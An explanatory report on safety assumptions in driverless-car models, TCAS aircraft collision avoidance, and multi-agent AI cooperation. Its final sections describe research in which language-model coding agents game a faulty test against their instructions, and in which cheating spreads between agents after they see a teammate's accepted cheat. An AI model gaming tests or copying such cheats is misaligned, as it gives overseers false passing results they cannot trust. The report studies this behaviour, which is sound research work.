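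| Share following too closely | Boulevard, human | Boulevard, automated | Highway, human | Highway, automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| While staying in lane | 52% | 3% | 61% | 1% |
| Just after another car merged in front | 48% | 11% | 79% | 14% |

They concluded that automated cars could keep a safe distance and still fit in with traffic. But they assumed that both cars brake equally hard, at 8 m/s². At equal speeds, the two braking distances cancel out, so a car doing 20 m/s needs a gap of only 6 metres. A 20-metre gap easily passes their test, but it is half of what the car would need with the braking values in the RSS example.

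Their recordings also show that leaving a shorter gap wouldn't reliably keep other cars out. In 24% of merges on the boulevard and 29% on the highway, the gap was already too short for a human driver just before the car merged.

### Blameless and still struck

Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if they failed to make the proper response. When one car follows another, the driver behind has nearly all of the duty, while the leader mainly has to avoid braking harder than the limit. If the limit is 8 m/s² and phantom braking slows a driverless car at 7 m/s², a driver who runs into it is responsible. The same is true if the car stops unexpectedly at an amber light. A fleet could therefore follow the rules perfectly and still often be struck from behind.

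The fifth rule helps only a little. It requires a car to get out of the way of a driver who isn't responding properly, if it can do so safely, but a car that has just stopped behind a queue may have nowhere to go.

The limit can also lead to misplaced blame. Suppose a driver brakes at 9 m/s² to avoid a child, and a follower who has kept the minimum distance hits the car. The leader would be responsible under RSS for exceeding the limit of 8 m/s². *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) similarly objects that RSS can assign responsibility badly when someone departs from a proper response in a way that benefits other road users.

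*Dilemma of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Longitudinal Mixed Autonomous Vehicles Flow* (Qi, 2024) considers a car between human drivers who ignore the rules. The car may have to choose between hitting the car in front and being hit from behind. Qi proposes that the car keep a larger gap than the rules require and prepare to brake moderately.

Extra room in front of our car protects it from the driver behind, because it can brake more gently. Suppose three cars are travelling in a line at 20 m/s, with ours in the middle, and the one in front brakes at 8 m/s². Our car takes half a second to respond. The driver behind is only 10 metres away, takes one second to react and brakes at 7 m/s². If our car has 20 metres in front of it, it must brake at 5.7 m/s² to stop in time, and the driver behind hits it. With 40.4 metres, it can brake at 3.6 m/s², and the driver behind also stops in time.

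Using recorded traffic, Qi estimated that if half of all vehicles adopted this strategy, the risk from human error would fall by 80%. The road would also carry less traffic, and how much less would depend on the speed of the surrounding vehicles.

### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

The IEEE, an engineering association, published a standard for assumptions like these, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users that developers must consider in their safety models, whether or not they use RSS.

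IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) illustrates the idea with a pedestrian beside the road. A car could assume that the pedestrian might jump into its path at any moment, or it could rely on experience of what people do. If it assumed the worst, it would have to drive very slowly past every pavement with people on it. In one example from the original RSS paper, a pedestrian standing on a residential road takes half a second to respond and can accelerate or brake at 2 m/s². The pedestrian could then move half a metre before stopping, so a car needs to be able to stay at least that far away.

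Each assumption sets a limit on how other road users move. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) gives examples such as the highest speed another road user will reach, forwards or sideways, and the lowest rate at which they will slow down. This minimum braking rate matters when the car relies on someone else to stop, whereas the following-distance formula uses the maximum rate at which the car in front will brake.

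A developer who follows the standard still has important choices to make. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that the standard covers only a minimum set of assumptions about movement and leaves further refinement to regulators or manufacturers. IEEE (2024) later published a recommended practice, IEEE 3321, on how to find suitable values for a scenario, update them as the scenario unfolds and check the choice. The working group has also completed an amendment to the original standard, IEEE 2846a-2025.

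Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought regulators should set the parameter values, because these determine what every driver may assume about the others. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for an open-source version of RSS, describes its values as "only suggestions and open for discussion".

### Setting the limits from local traffic

A developer could estimate the leader's braking limit for a new city by recording local traffic, finding the hard stops, and choosing a limit that covers nearly all of them. Suppose 99% of hard stops there are at 6 m/s² or less. If the developer chooses 6, the car needs a gap of 32.0 metres instead of 40.4, but one hard stop in 100 exceeds the assumed limit.

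If each car in a fleet meets a hard-braking leader once every 1,000 miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a week would meet 2,000 of them, 20 of which would brake harder than 6 m/s². Few of these encounters would end in a crash. Even if the leader braked at 8 m/s², a follower that was 32.0 metres back and not accelerating could avoid a crash by braking at 4.3 m/s² instead of 4. The car could probably brake that hard, but the proof would no longer guarantee its safety.

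The developer should measure how hard local drivers brake when another car is behind them, not how much room local drivers leave to the car in front. A habit of leaving 20 metres shows what gap people tolerate. If the developer adjusted the formula to give 20 metres, they would in effect assume that no driver in front brakes harder than 4.4 m/s², even if the recordings included harder braking.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that well-chosen values strike a "culturally sensitive balance" between safety and usefulness, so a car can follow local norms. Local habits involve more than speed and braking. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logic, suggests developing versions for different countries and driving cultures, and accounting for whether a car is signalling. A driver who has seen a turn signal has more reason to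 expect the car to move over.

*SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting traffic, estimates RSS limits from the past movements of nearby road users instead of using fixed values throughout. This is meant to make its predictions less cautious and more realistic. But a driver's recent movements rarely include an emergency stop, so an estimate of maximum braking based on them could easily be too low.

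### How the choices affect safety and traffic

Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, tried to make the model less cautious. They took 6,146 recorded cases of one car following another on Shanghai freeways, including 223 near crashes, and simulated each with RSS controlling the following car. Their modified version replaced the formula's maximum acceleration with the car's most recent acceleration, if positive, and added a small gap for when the cars are standing still.

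The modified version allowed higher average speeds and shorter gaps. In the 45 mph example, a car that isn't accelerating would need 35.0 metres instead of 40.4, before adding the standstill gap. RSS made at least 80% of the near crashes less severe. With one of the two controllers tested, the modified version raised the average minimum time to collision from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds in most of the near crashes. The change requires nothing more of other drivers, because it uses information the car has about itself.

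*ScenePilot* (2026), a system that generates dangerous test scenarios, attributes the model's caution mainly to the response time and weak braking that the model assumes for the follower. This fits the worked example, where the minimum distance would fall from 40.4 metres to 12.8 if the follower could also brake at 8 m/s².

A fixed set of values is hard to defend because braking depends on the weather. Suppose that on snow the follower can count on only 2 m/s² and the leader can brake at up to 4 m/s². The minimum gap at 20 m/s rises to 70.5 metres, which would be needlessly long on a dry road, while the dry-road gap would be dangerously short on snow. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) proposes dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, each with its own limits. The car can then be proved safe within each set, but it remains uncertain whether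 the car has identified the right one.

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) automates that step. Every two seconds, a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, labels the road surface, weather and lighting from the front camera's view. The system uses these labels to set the RSS limits, and a separate controller drives within them. In simulation, the system completed every trial and did better than a conventional controller with fixed limits. Adjusting for grip and adjusting for visibility each helped. But if the model labels a snowy road as dry, the car will keep too short a gap and have no warning that its guarantee no longer holds.

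Yang and colleagues adapt the car's driving to the weather rather than to local drivers. They cite earlier calibration studies in which parameter values that matched average human driving could be too risky in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones.

### What the proof guarantees

The best argument for RSS is that other people can check it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, to confirm that the rules for following another car prevent collisions. It then produced code that keeps this guarantee.

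A developer can also use RSS to supervise software that is too complicated to prove safe. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which an ordinary planner drives until the distance falls below the RSS minimum. A simpler backup program then takes over and makes the proper response, and the planner resumes once the distance is comfortably safe. The planner could be a neural network that nobody fully understands, since the proof depends only on the backup and the switching between the two programs. If the developer replaced RSS with a learned model of how drivers respond, a regulator might have no single number to question.

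The guarantee applies only where the assumptions hold, and some are hard to confirm. Koopman and colleagues note that new tyres, upgraded brakes and even the strength of a driver's leg can make the leader stop faster than expected. Worn or overheated brakes can make the follower stop more slowly. Requiring cars to limit their braking would make the assumption about the leader more reliable, but it would lengthen stopping distances when something other than a car is in the way.

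They also found crashes that the original formula misses because it compares only the cars' final positions. In an example from Althoff and Lösch, a car doing 30 m/s is 20 metres behind one doing 20 m/s. The leader brakes at 3 m/s², and the follower brakes at 10 m/s² after a one-second delay. The formula puts the follower's stopping point about 12 metres behind the leader's, but the cars would collide before they stopped. The original proof is still correct, because it assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the leader might, but a developer who used the formula outside that condition could get an unsafe distance. Koopman and colleagues added a second calculation to cover these cases.

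Because the assumptions are numbers, a company can also check them on the road. Its cars could record every time another driver exceeds an assumed limit, whether or not a crash follows. If drivers ahead of its cars in a new city brake harder than 6 m/s² five times as often as earlier recordings suggested, the company can increase the following distance before one of its cars hits someone.

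## Aircraft collision avoidance and the pilots who must obey it

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety depends on assumptions about how drivers behave, but nobody has trained drivers to meet them. In aviation, the authorities can both design the equipment and decide how pilots should respond to it. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which instructs the crew to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany because one crew obeyed TCAS and the other obeyed an air traffic controller.

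### How two aircraft coordinate

TCAS works independently of ground controllers. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to calculate each aircraft's altitude, distance, direction and closing speed. Every second, it recalculates the time until the closest approach. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the German investigators' report on the collision, gives the warning times at high altitude. If two aircraft are due to pass too close, each crew hears "traffic, traffic" 48 seconds before the closest approach. At 35 seconds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend".

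When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate by radio. One picks a direction and transmits its choice, and the other takes the opposite direction. If both pick the same direction at once, the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches.

The pilot should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds, at about a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, and reach 1,500 feet per minute. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height and receive advisories 35 seconds before they would meet. A crew that responds as expected will climb or descend about 710 feet in that time.

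| Crew told to descend | Crew told to climb | Vertical gap when they meet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complies | Complies | 1,420 feet |
| Complies | Complies 10 seconds late | 1,170 feet |
| Complies | Does nothing | 710 feet |
| Complies | Descends at the same rate | 0 feet |

If a crew ignores its advisory, the other crew's manoeuvre still protects it. But if it does the opposite of what the advisory says, it cancels that protection, and both aircraft would have been safer if the other crew had done nothing.

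### The warning from Japan

On 31 January 2001, a controller noticed that two Japan Airlines jets near the city of Yaizu were on course to collide. The controller told the Boeing 747 to descend just as TCAS advised it to climb. *Near collision over Yaizu* (2022), a bulletin from Europe's air traffic management organisation, EUROCONTROL, reports that the 747's pilot could see the other aircraft's trail, judged that descending would resolve the conflict, and assumed that the controller had taken all the traffic into account. The other jet, a DC-10, was following its own TCAS advisory to descend.

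The two aircraft were carrying 677 people. Both crews made last-moment manoeuvres, and the 747 passed about 130 feet below the DC-10. The sudden movement injured 100 people on the 747. If the 747's crew had obeyed TCAS, their aircraft would have been about 2,000 feet higher when the two crossed.

In an interim report that June, Japanese investigators said the manoeuvre against TCAS was part of the cause. They recommended studying how pilots react to these warnings, according to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001). They also wanted international rules to give TCAS priority over controllers, but by the time Fullbrook (2002) reported this, the same conflict between instructions had led to the collision in Germany.

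### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying north near Lake Constance at 36,000 feet. A Tupolev 154 with 69 people aboard was flying west at the same height. The controller in Zurich was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and was busy with a third aircraft. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning and the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe noticed the danger and tried eleven times to call Zurich.

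| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | TCAS announces traffic | TCAS announces traffic |
| 43 | Controller begins an instruction to descend | |
| 36 | Crew starts to descend as TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent, and the crew complies |
| 29 | Controller repeats the instruction | |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent, and the crew complies |
| 13 | | Crew reports its descent, but the controller doesn't hear |
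| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | |

A copilot with no official role on the Tupolev's flight pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then told the crew that the Boeing was at 36,000 feet and to their right, when it was to their left and already descending. After the Tupolev began its descent, the controller thought the problem was solved and turned to a third aircraft. The Boeing and the Tupolev collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people on board died.

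TCAS worked as designed, and the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them. The controller's instruction might also have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, because the Tupolev would then have passed about 1,100 feet below it. The BFU concluded that the crew of the Boeing reacted correctly, but the Boeing's descent was safe only if the Tupolev didn't descend too.

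### Guidance that pointed both ways

The rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, let pilots use their "best judgement" and did not make clear what to do if a controller contradicted TCAS. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. The Tupolev's operating manual described controllers' instructions as the most important protection against collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres contrary to a TCAS advisory.

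The Boeing's operator had based its training on clearer American guidance, and its pilots had practised in a simulator. The Tupolev's pilots had passed a TCAS course but had no simulator practice. They also had little experience flying with TCAS, because Russia did not require it on domestic flights.

A Russian right-of-way rule would have assigned the opposite directions, with the Tupolev descending and the Boeing climbing. It required a pilot who noticed an aircraft at the same height on the left to descend, and one who noticed an aircraft on the right to climb. The rule did not apply in German airspace, and BFU does not list it as a cause. But it shows that either assignment could have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed the same one.

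### Changing the rule and the software

After the two events, ICAO changed its rules so that pilots must now follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. IATA, the airlines' trade association, repeats this requirement in its guidance. Controllers were already supposed to stop directing an aircraft once its crew reported an advisory, but at Überlingen the report came too late and the controller missed it. BFU therefore recommended that aircraft transmit advisories to controllers automatically.

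Engineers also improved how TCAS responds when a crew disobeys. The version on both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse its advice, but only after the aircraft had swapped places vertically and were more than 100 feet apart. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended at nearly the same height, so they never met that condition. EUROCONTROL simulated the encounter with a modification to TCAS that engineers had developed before the accident. In the simulation, TCAS reversed its advice, and the aircraft would have passed safely if the Boeing's crew had complied. Europe now requires version 7.1 of TCAS, which allows reversals in cases like these.

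A reversal is also risky, because the disobedient crew may change its mind at the same moment. Frequent reversals would also make pilots trust the system less, which is why the original conditions for a reversal were so strict.

Some failures came from the wording of the system's instructions. Learmount describes an Airbus A319 crew who heard "adjust vertical speed", which meant they should climb more slowly, but climbed much faster. Version 7.1 of the system replaced that phrase with "level off".

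### How often pilots comply

Pilots do not always follow the rule, even though it is clear. Fortune (2015) reported a EUROCONTROL study of more than 800 flights in which about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action, rising to 36% for follow-up alarms.

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace. They found 1,256 initial advisories in over nine million flight hours, or about one every 7,000 hours. For each advisory that lasted at least eight seconds, they checked how the aircraft was moving eight seconds after it began.

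*What's going on up there?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, reports that crews followed only 38% of advisories by a strict method of counting, and ignored or did the opposite of 58%. FlightGlobal reported that pilots' and controllers' associations found the trend "alarming". However, the strict method makes no allowance for reaction time. Many of the "opposite" responses came from crews who were climbing or descending quickly when TCAS advised them to level off, and who levelled off late. For advisories to stop climbing, the share of opposite responses fell from 42% after eight seconds to 14% after 16.

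The other method allows crews five seconds to react and a normal rate of acceleration. It shows more accurately what they were trying to do.

| Response after eight seconds | All advisories | Climb or descend only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed | 55% | 31% |
| Too weak | 31% | 39% |
| None | 9% | 23% |
| Opposite | 1% | 3% |
| Excessive | 4% | 3% |

Even at these rates, crews have good reason to obey. Suppose TCAS advises one crew to climb and the other to descend, and the second crew behaves like those in the last column. Both aircraft will go the same way about 3% of the time if the first crew climbs, and about 73% of the time if it descends. The rates may differ when both aircraft receive advisories, since only one did in 84% of the recorded encounters.

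The recorded miss distances follow the same order as the calculated ones. In close encounters with an advisory to descend, the average vertical gap was 393 feet when the crew complied and 250 feet when it did nothing. In the one encounter where the crew did the opposite, the gap was 69 feet. These figures come from only 18 encounters, so the averages are rough.

EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not followed* reports a survey of 3,800 pilots, who said they had not followed 15% of advisories. The main reason, given in 45% of these cases, was that they could see the other aircraft. The 747's pilot at Yaizu made the same mistake. Judging another aircraft's path by eye is very hard at high speed, and the aircraft in view may not be the one that triggered the advisory.

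Pilots also get too little practice for an event this rare. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Survey* found that training covered some of the less common advisories only about 30% of the time. Surprise advisories in simulator sessions can help, and Airbus offers an autopilot function that helps crews follow advisories. Pilots can prevent needless advisories by climbing or descending more slowly as they near their assigned altitude.

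### ACAS X and its model of the pilot

Engineers wrote TCAS's rules by hand and adjusted them over many years. For its successor, ACAS X, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and elsewhere had a computer work out the best advice from a model of how aircraft and pilots behave.

The model describes an encounter by the difference in height, both vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are close horizontally, and the current advisory. It gives probabilities for what happens in the next second, including whether the pilot responds. The designers assign a very large penalty to a near collision and smaller penalties to alerts and reversals. Using a method called dynamic programming, the computer starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards to find the advice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. The results go into a table, where the equipment on the aircraft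 looks them up during flight.

An example with invented numbers shows why the pilot model matters. Two aircraft are 35 seconds apart, with a 2% chance of colliding if nobody acts. The penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 10 for an alert. The system can alert now or wait ten seconds, by which time 90% of such encounters will have proved harmless and need no alert. The pilot must start responding at least 15 seconds before the aircraft meet to avoid a collision.

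If every pilot responds exactly five seconds after an alert, delaying the alert by ten seconds is safe. But suppose that a pilot who hasn't yet responded has a one-in-six chance of doing so each second. The average delay is still five seconds, but some pilots take far longer. The chance that a pilot responds too late is (5/6)²⁰, or 2.6%, if the alert comes now, and (5/6)¹⁰, or 16%, if it comes ten seconds later.

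| Pilots in the model | Expected cost of alerting now | Expected cost of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All start after five seconds | 10 | 1 |
| Delay varies, averaging five seconds | 15 | 33 |
| Delay varies, and 10% never respond | 35 | 50 |

Pilots vary in how quickly they respond to an alert, so a system designed for them alerts earlier than one that assumes every pilot responds on time, which would sometimes alert too late. Alerting earlier also produces more needless alerts. This limits how early the system can alert, because pilots who hear many needless alerts may start to ignore them.

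To test a design, researchers build an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come close, based on radar recordings. They use it to generate very large numbers of encounters and simulate each with and without the system. They repeat the simulations with pilots who respond promptly, slowly or not at all. The usual measure is the risk ratio, the chance of a near collision with the system divided by the chance without it. In the invented example, alerting immediately gives a risk ratio of 0 with punctual pilots, 0.03 with varied ones and 0.12 if 10% never respond.

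Blajev and Drozdowski estimate in *TCAS RA not followed* that TCAS in service cuts the risk of mid-air collision by a factor of about five (a risk ratio of 0.2). They add that better compliance would reduce the risk further.

### Why roads are harder

A TCAS computer can coordinate with the other aircraft which way each should go. Two driverless cars from one company could do something similar, but they couldn't do it with human drivers, or with pedestrians and cyclists, who carry no transponder. A car about to stop at an amber light can only show its brake lights and allow for the driver behind to respond slowly.

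Pilots also have about 35 seconds and usually have empty sky above and below them, while a driver may have two seconds and only the next lane to move into, which may be full.

ICAO could set one rule for airline crews worldwide, and airlines could train and test their pilots on it. Traffic law varies from place to place, and most drivers never take another test after their first, so no authority could teach every driver a new response to driverless cars within a few years. Aviation authorities can also check whether their rule works, because aircraft transmit their collision-avoidance advisories to radar stations. Nobody keeps a comparable record of how drivers respond when the car in front brakes.

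Even with these advantages, nearly a quarter of crews had not responded eight seconds after an advisory to climb or descend. Developers of driverless cars can follow aviation in modelling slow and unresponsive people, both when they choose the limits in a safety model and when they simulate road users for testing.

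## Software agents among rule-breakers

Airline crews have one rule for collision warnings and authorities that train and check them, but software agents often have neither. They may work with agents from other developers, or with hundreds of copies of themselves, and some of those agents will break a rule because they gain from it. An agent that keeps the rule can then fail in two ways. The others may exploit its restraint and leave it worse off, or it may learn from them to break the rule too.

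An agent avoids exploitation by responding to what others do, but this is also how it picks up their bad behaviour, so it is hard to prevent both.

### Cooperating with defectors

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

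Suppose an agent plays ten rounds with each partner. A share q of partners always defect. The rest play tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. An agent that always cooperates earns 30 points from a tit-for-tat partner and nothing from a defector, so it averages 30(1 − q) points per partner.

If the agent plays tit for tat itself, it still earns 30 points from a cooperative partner. Against a defector, it gets 0 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, so its average score is 30(1 − q) + 9q.

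| Share of partners who always defect | Always cooperates | Tit for tat | Always defects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30 | 30 | 14 |
| 20% | 24 | 25.8 | 13.2 |
| 50% | 15 | 19.5 | 12 |
| 80% | 6 | 13.2 | 10.8 |

Defecting earns a low score here because the tit-for-tat partners retaliate. If they always cooperated instead, a defector would take 50 points from each of them and come out ahead at any value of q. An agent that cooperates unconditionally can therefore harm others as well as itself by rewarding defection.

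Tit for tat copes badly with mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat agents defects by accident in the second round, they take turns retaliating until the game ends and earn a total of 51 points instead of 60. The strategy also needs repeated meetings with the same partner, who shouldn't know which round is the last, because nobody can retaliate after it.

Recent language models mostly defect when they play the prisoner's dilemma or a similar game only once. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models on four such games. The newer models defected nearly every time. GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games and had the lowest average score. In a simulation where users switched to whichever models scored best, GPT-4o died out. The researchers had told every model to maximise its own points, so the result doesn't show how the models would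 behave under other instructions.

### Melting Pot

Developers often train agents with the same companions throughout, so a good training score may only show that those agents work well together. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a DeepMind test suite that places trained agents among unfamiliar ones. Each test combines a background population of agents, which the researchers trained separately, with a simulated world, such as an orchard where apples stop growing back if players strip a patch bare. The agents under test can practise in the world beforehand, but not with the background population.

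In "resident mode", the tested agents are the majority and a few strangers join them, which usually shows whether their way of cooperating survives newcomers. In "visitor mode", the tested agents are outnumbered, and one may be alone among strangers. This tests whether they can work out the local conventions and follow them. A further test fills the world with copies of a single agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

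Leibo and colleagues illustrate the need for these tests with the example of a self-driving car maker that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Stopping at an amber light can be the wrong policy for a small minority of cars but the right one if they make up most of the traffic, so a good test result in one case doesn't guarantee a good result in the other.

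The researchers tested three learning methods across 21 worlds. They also trained a "prosocial" version of each, in which the agents shared their rewards. Overall, the prosocial agents did worse in the tests than the selfish ones. In two coordination games, prosocial agents trained by two of the methods had matched their selfish counterparts during training, but their test scores were closer to those of an agent moving at random. These agents had played only with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them.

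Selfish training wasn't always better. In a game where someone has to stop picking berries to clean a polluted river, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random. The background populations also earned more, on average, when the tested agents were prosocial, a benefit that the tested agents' own scores don't include.

The copies test revealed a different weakness. In a game about running chemical reactions, some agents had learned one specialised job and relied on others to do the rest. They did well in mixed groups but badly when every player was a copy of the same agent.

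### Sharing a lake

Melting Pot's agents learned by trial and error and could not talk to each other. Language-model agents can negotiate, and their training data includes a great deal of text about how people share things. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such agents could manage a shared resource in a simulation called GovSim.

In one version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately choose their catches, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. Across the lake and two similar scenarios, the best of the 15 models, GPT-4o, kept the resource from collapsing for all 12 months in an average of 53.3% of runs.

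The researchers then gave four GPT-4o agents three months to settle on a norm before adding a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell to 33.3%, and the average amount each agent collected roughly halved. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then took less after the others objected.

One greedy agent can empty the lake in three months. If four agents keep to 10 tons each and a newcomer takes 20, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 after one month and 40 after two. In the third month, they try to take 60 tons from a lake that holds 40. The four could save the lake by cutting their catches to 7.5 tons each, but this would let the newcomer keep its 20. If they played tit for tat instead, all five agents would take 20 tons and empty a full lake in a month. Retaliation works in the prisoner's dilemma because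 it hurts only the defector, whereas overfishing hurts everyone.

Several newer models sustain the resource when every agent cooperates, but they still often fail when one doesn't. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025), in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, found that groups of four GPT-5-mini or GPT-4.1-mini agents always lasted the full 12 rounds. With one uncooperative agent, the survival rate fell to 20% for GPT-5-mini and zero for GPT-4.1-mini. The uncooperative agents followed detailed plans that the researchers' software revised every round, so they were probably harder to deal with than GovSim's newcomer.

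A group can also collapse without a hostile newcomer. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) reports a similar game in which groups of GPT-5, GPT-4o or o3 agents with equal power sustained the resource in all five runs. When one agent could choose last and take as much as it liked, the GPT-5 groups failed in every run and the o3 groups in three of five, while the GPT-4o groups still survived. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, so the difference came from the extra power given to one of them.

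### Conventions and committed minorities

Groups of agents can develop conventions that nobody programmed. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed this in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025). They repeatedly paired agents at random from a population of 24 and had each choose one of ten letters. A pair gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings, and its instructions didn't mention a wider population.

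For three of the four models tested, the whole population settled on one letter within about 15 rounds, making that letter a convention, like driving on the right.

The researchers then started with populations that had already settled on one of two letters, and added agents that always chose the other. Once there were enough of these committed agents, everyone else switched. The share needed ranged from 2% (about one agent in a population of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the starting letter. An earlier experiment with people had supported a threshold of about 25%. In one case the population abandoned its letter without any committed agents.

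Some models had no measurable preference between two letters on the first move, yet their populations usually settled on the same one, which testing agents one at a time would not have predicted. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found that a group can settle on the option its members individually disfavour, and that the outcome becomes more predictable as the group grows. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), the pull of the majority stayed about the same or grew slightly as group size increased from 20 to 500.

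Switching letters harms nobody, and no instruction forbade it. An agent might hold out longer if it had been told to keep a rule.

### Cheating after a teammate's cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six models. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to suit particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed the test, report the fault, or cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

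In the team experiments, agents could open a record of their teammates' code. An automatic system labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. About 80% of the agents ran on the model gpt-5.6-luna, and all the results in this table come from that model.

| Situation | Share that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before any teammate had submitted work | 33% |
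| After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| After seeing an accepted cheat that an audit had reversed | 68% |
| After seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had judged | 34% |

Much of the rise from 7% to 33% came from one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents saw that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had no teammates to copy.

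The 94% comes from live teams, in which only 4% of agents cheated if their record contained only honest work. That comparison may exaggerate the influence of teammates, because a problem that one agent finds a way to cheat on is probably easier for the next agent to cheat on too. Vaid avoided this bias in other experiments by planting the record. Adding one accepted cheat still raised the cheating rate sharply in all three models tested this way: gpt-5.6-luna went from 44% to 96%, gpt-4.1 from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra from 17% to 58%.

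Rejecting the cheat deterred other agents much less than one might expect. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. The audit notice also recorded that the cheater had been penalised, but most agents still copied the cheat.

One explanation is that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. They often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, and they copied the same code more often when the record listed it as accepted. But the record also shows agents a method that works, which would explain why rejected cheats still spread. Both effects are probably present.

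Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception among the six models, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Its resistance may not carry over to other settings or versions. Vaid notes that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in experiments by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, 2026). Hu and colleagues also found that agents based on small open models could induce cheating in stronger closed ones.

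### New tasks and larger networks

An agent that had seen an accepted cheat was more likely to cheat on its next problem, even when that problem's record was empty. Within one conversation, 70% of these agents cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39% against 32%. Starting a new session may therefore remove most of the influence.

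Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. None of the code carried a label. On the first problem, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the cheating rate among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

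The honest agents' example did not stop the spread and may have made things worse. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, whereas none did when the record was empty. Warnings worked better. When the honest agents in the networks posted messages about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds. Warnings were less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. In small teams, 82% of agents then cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

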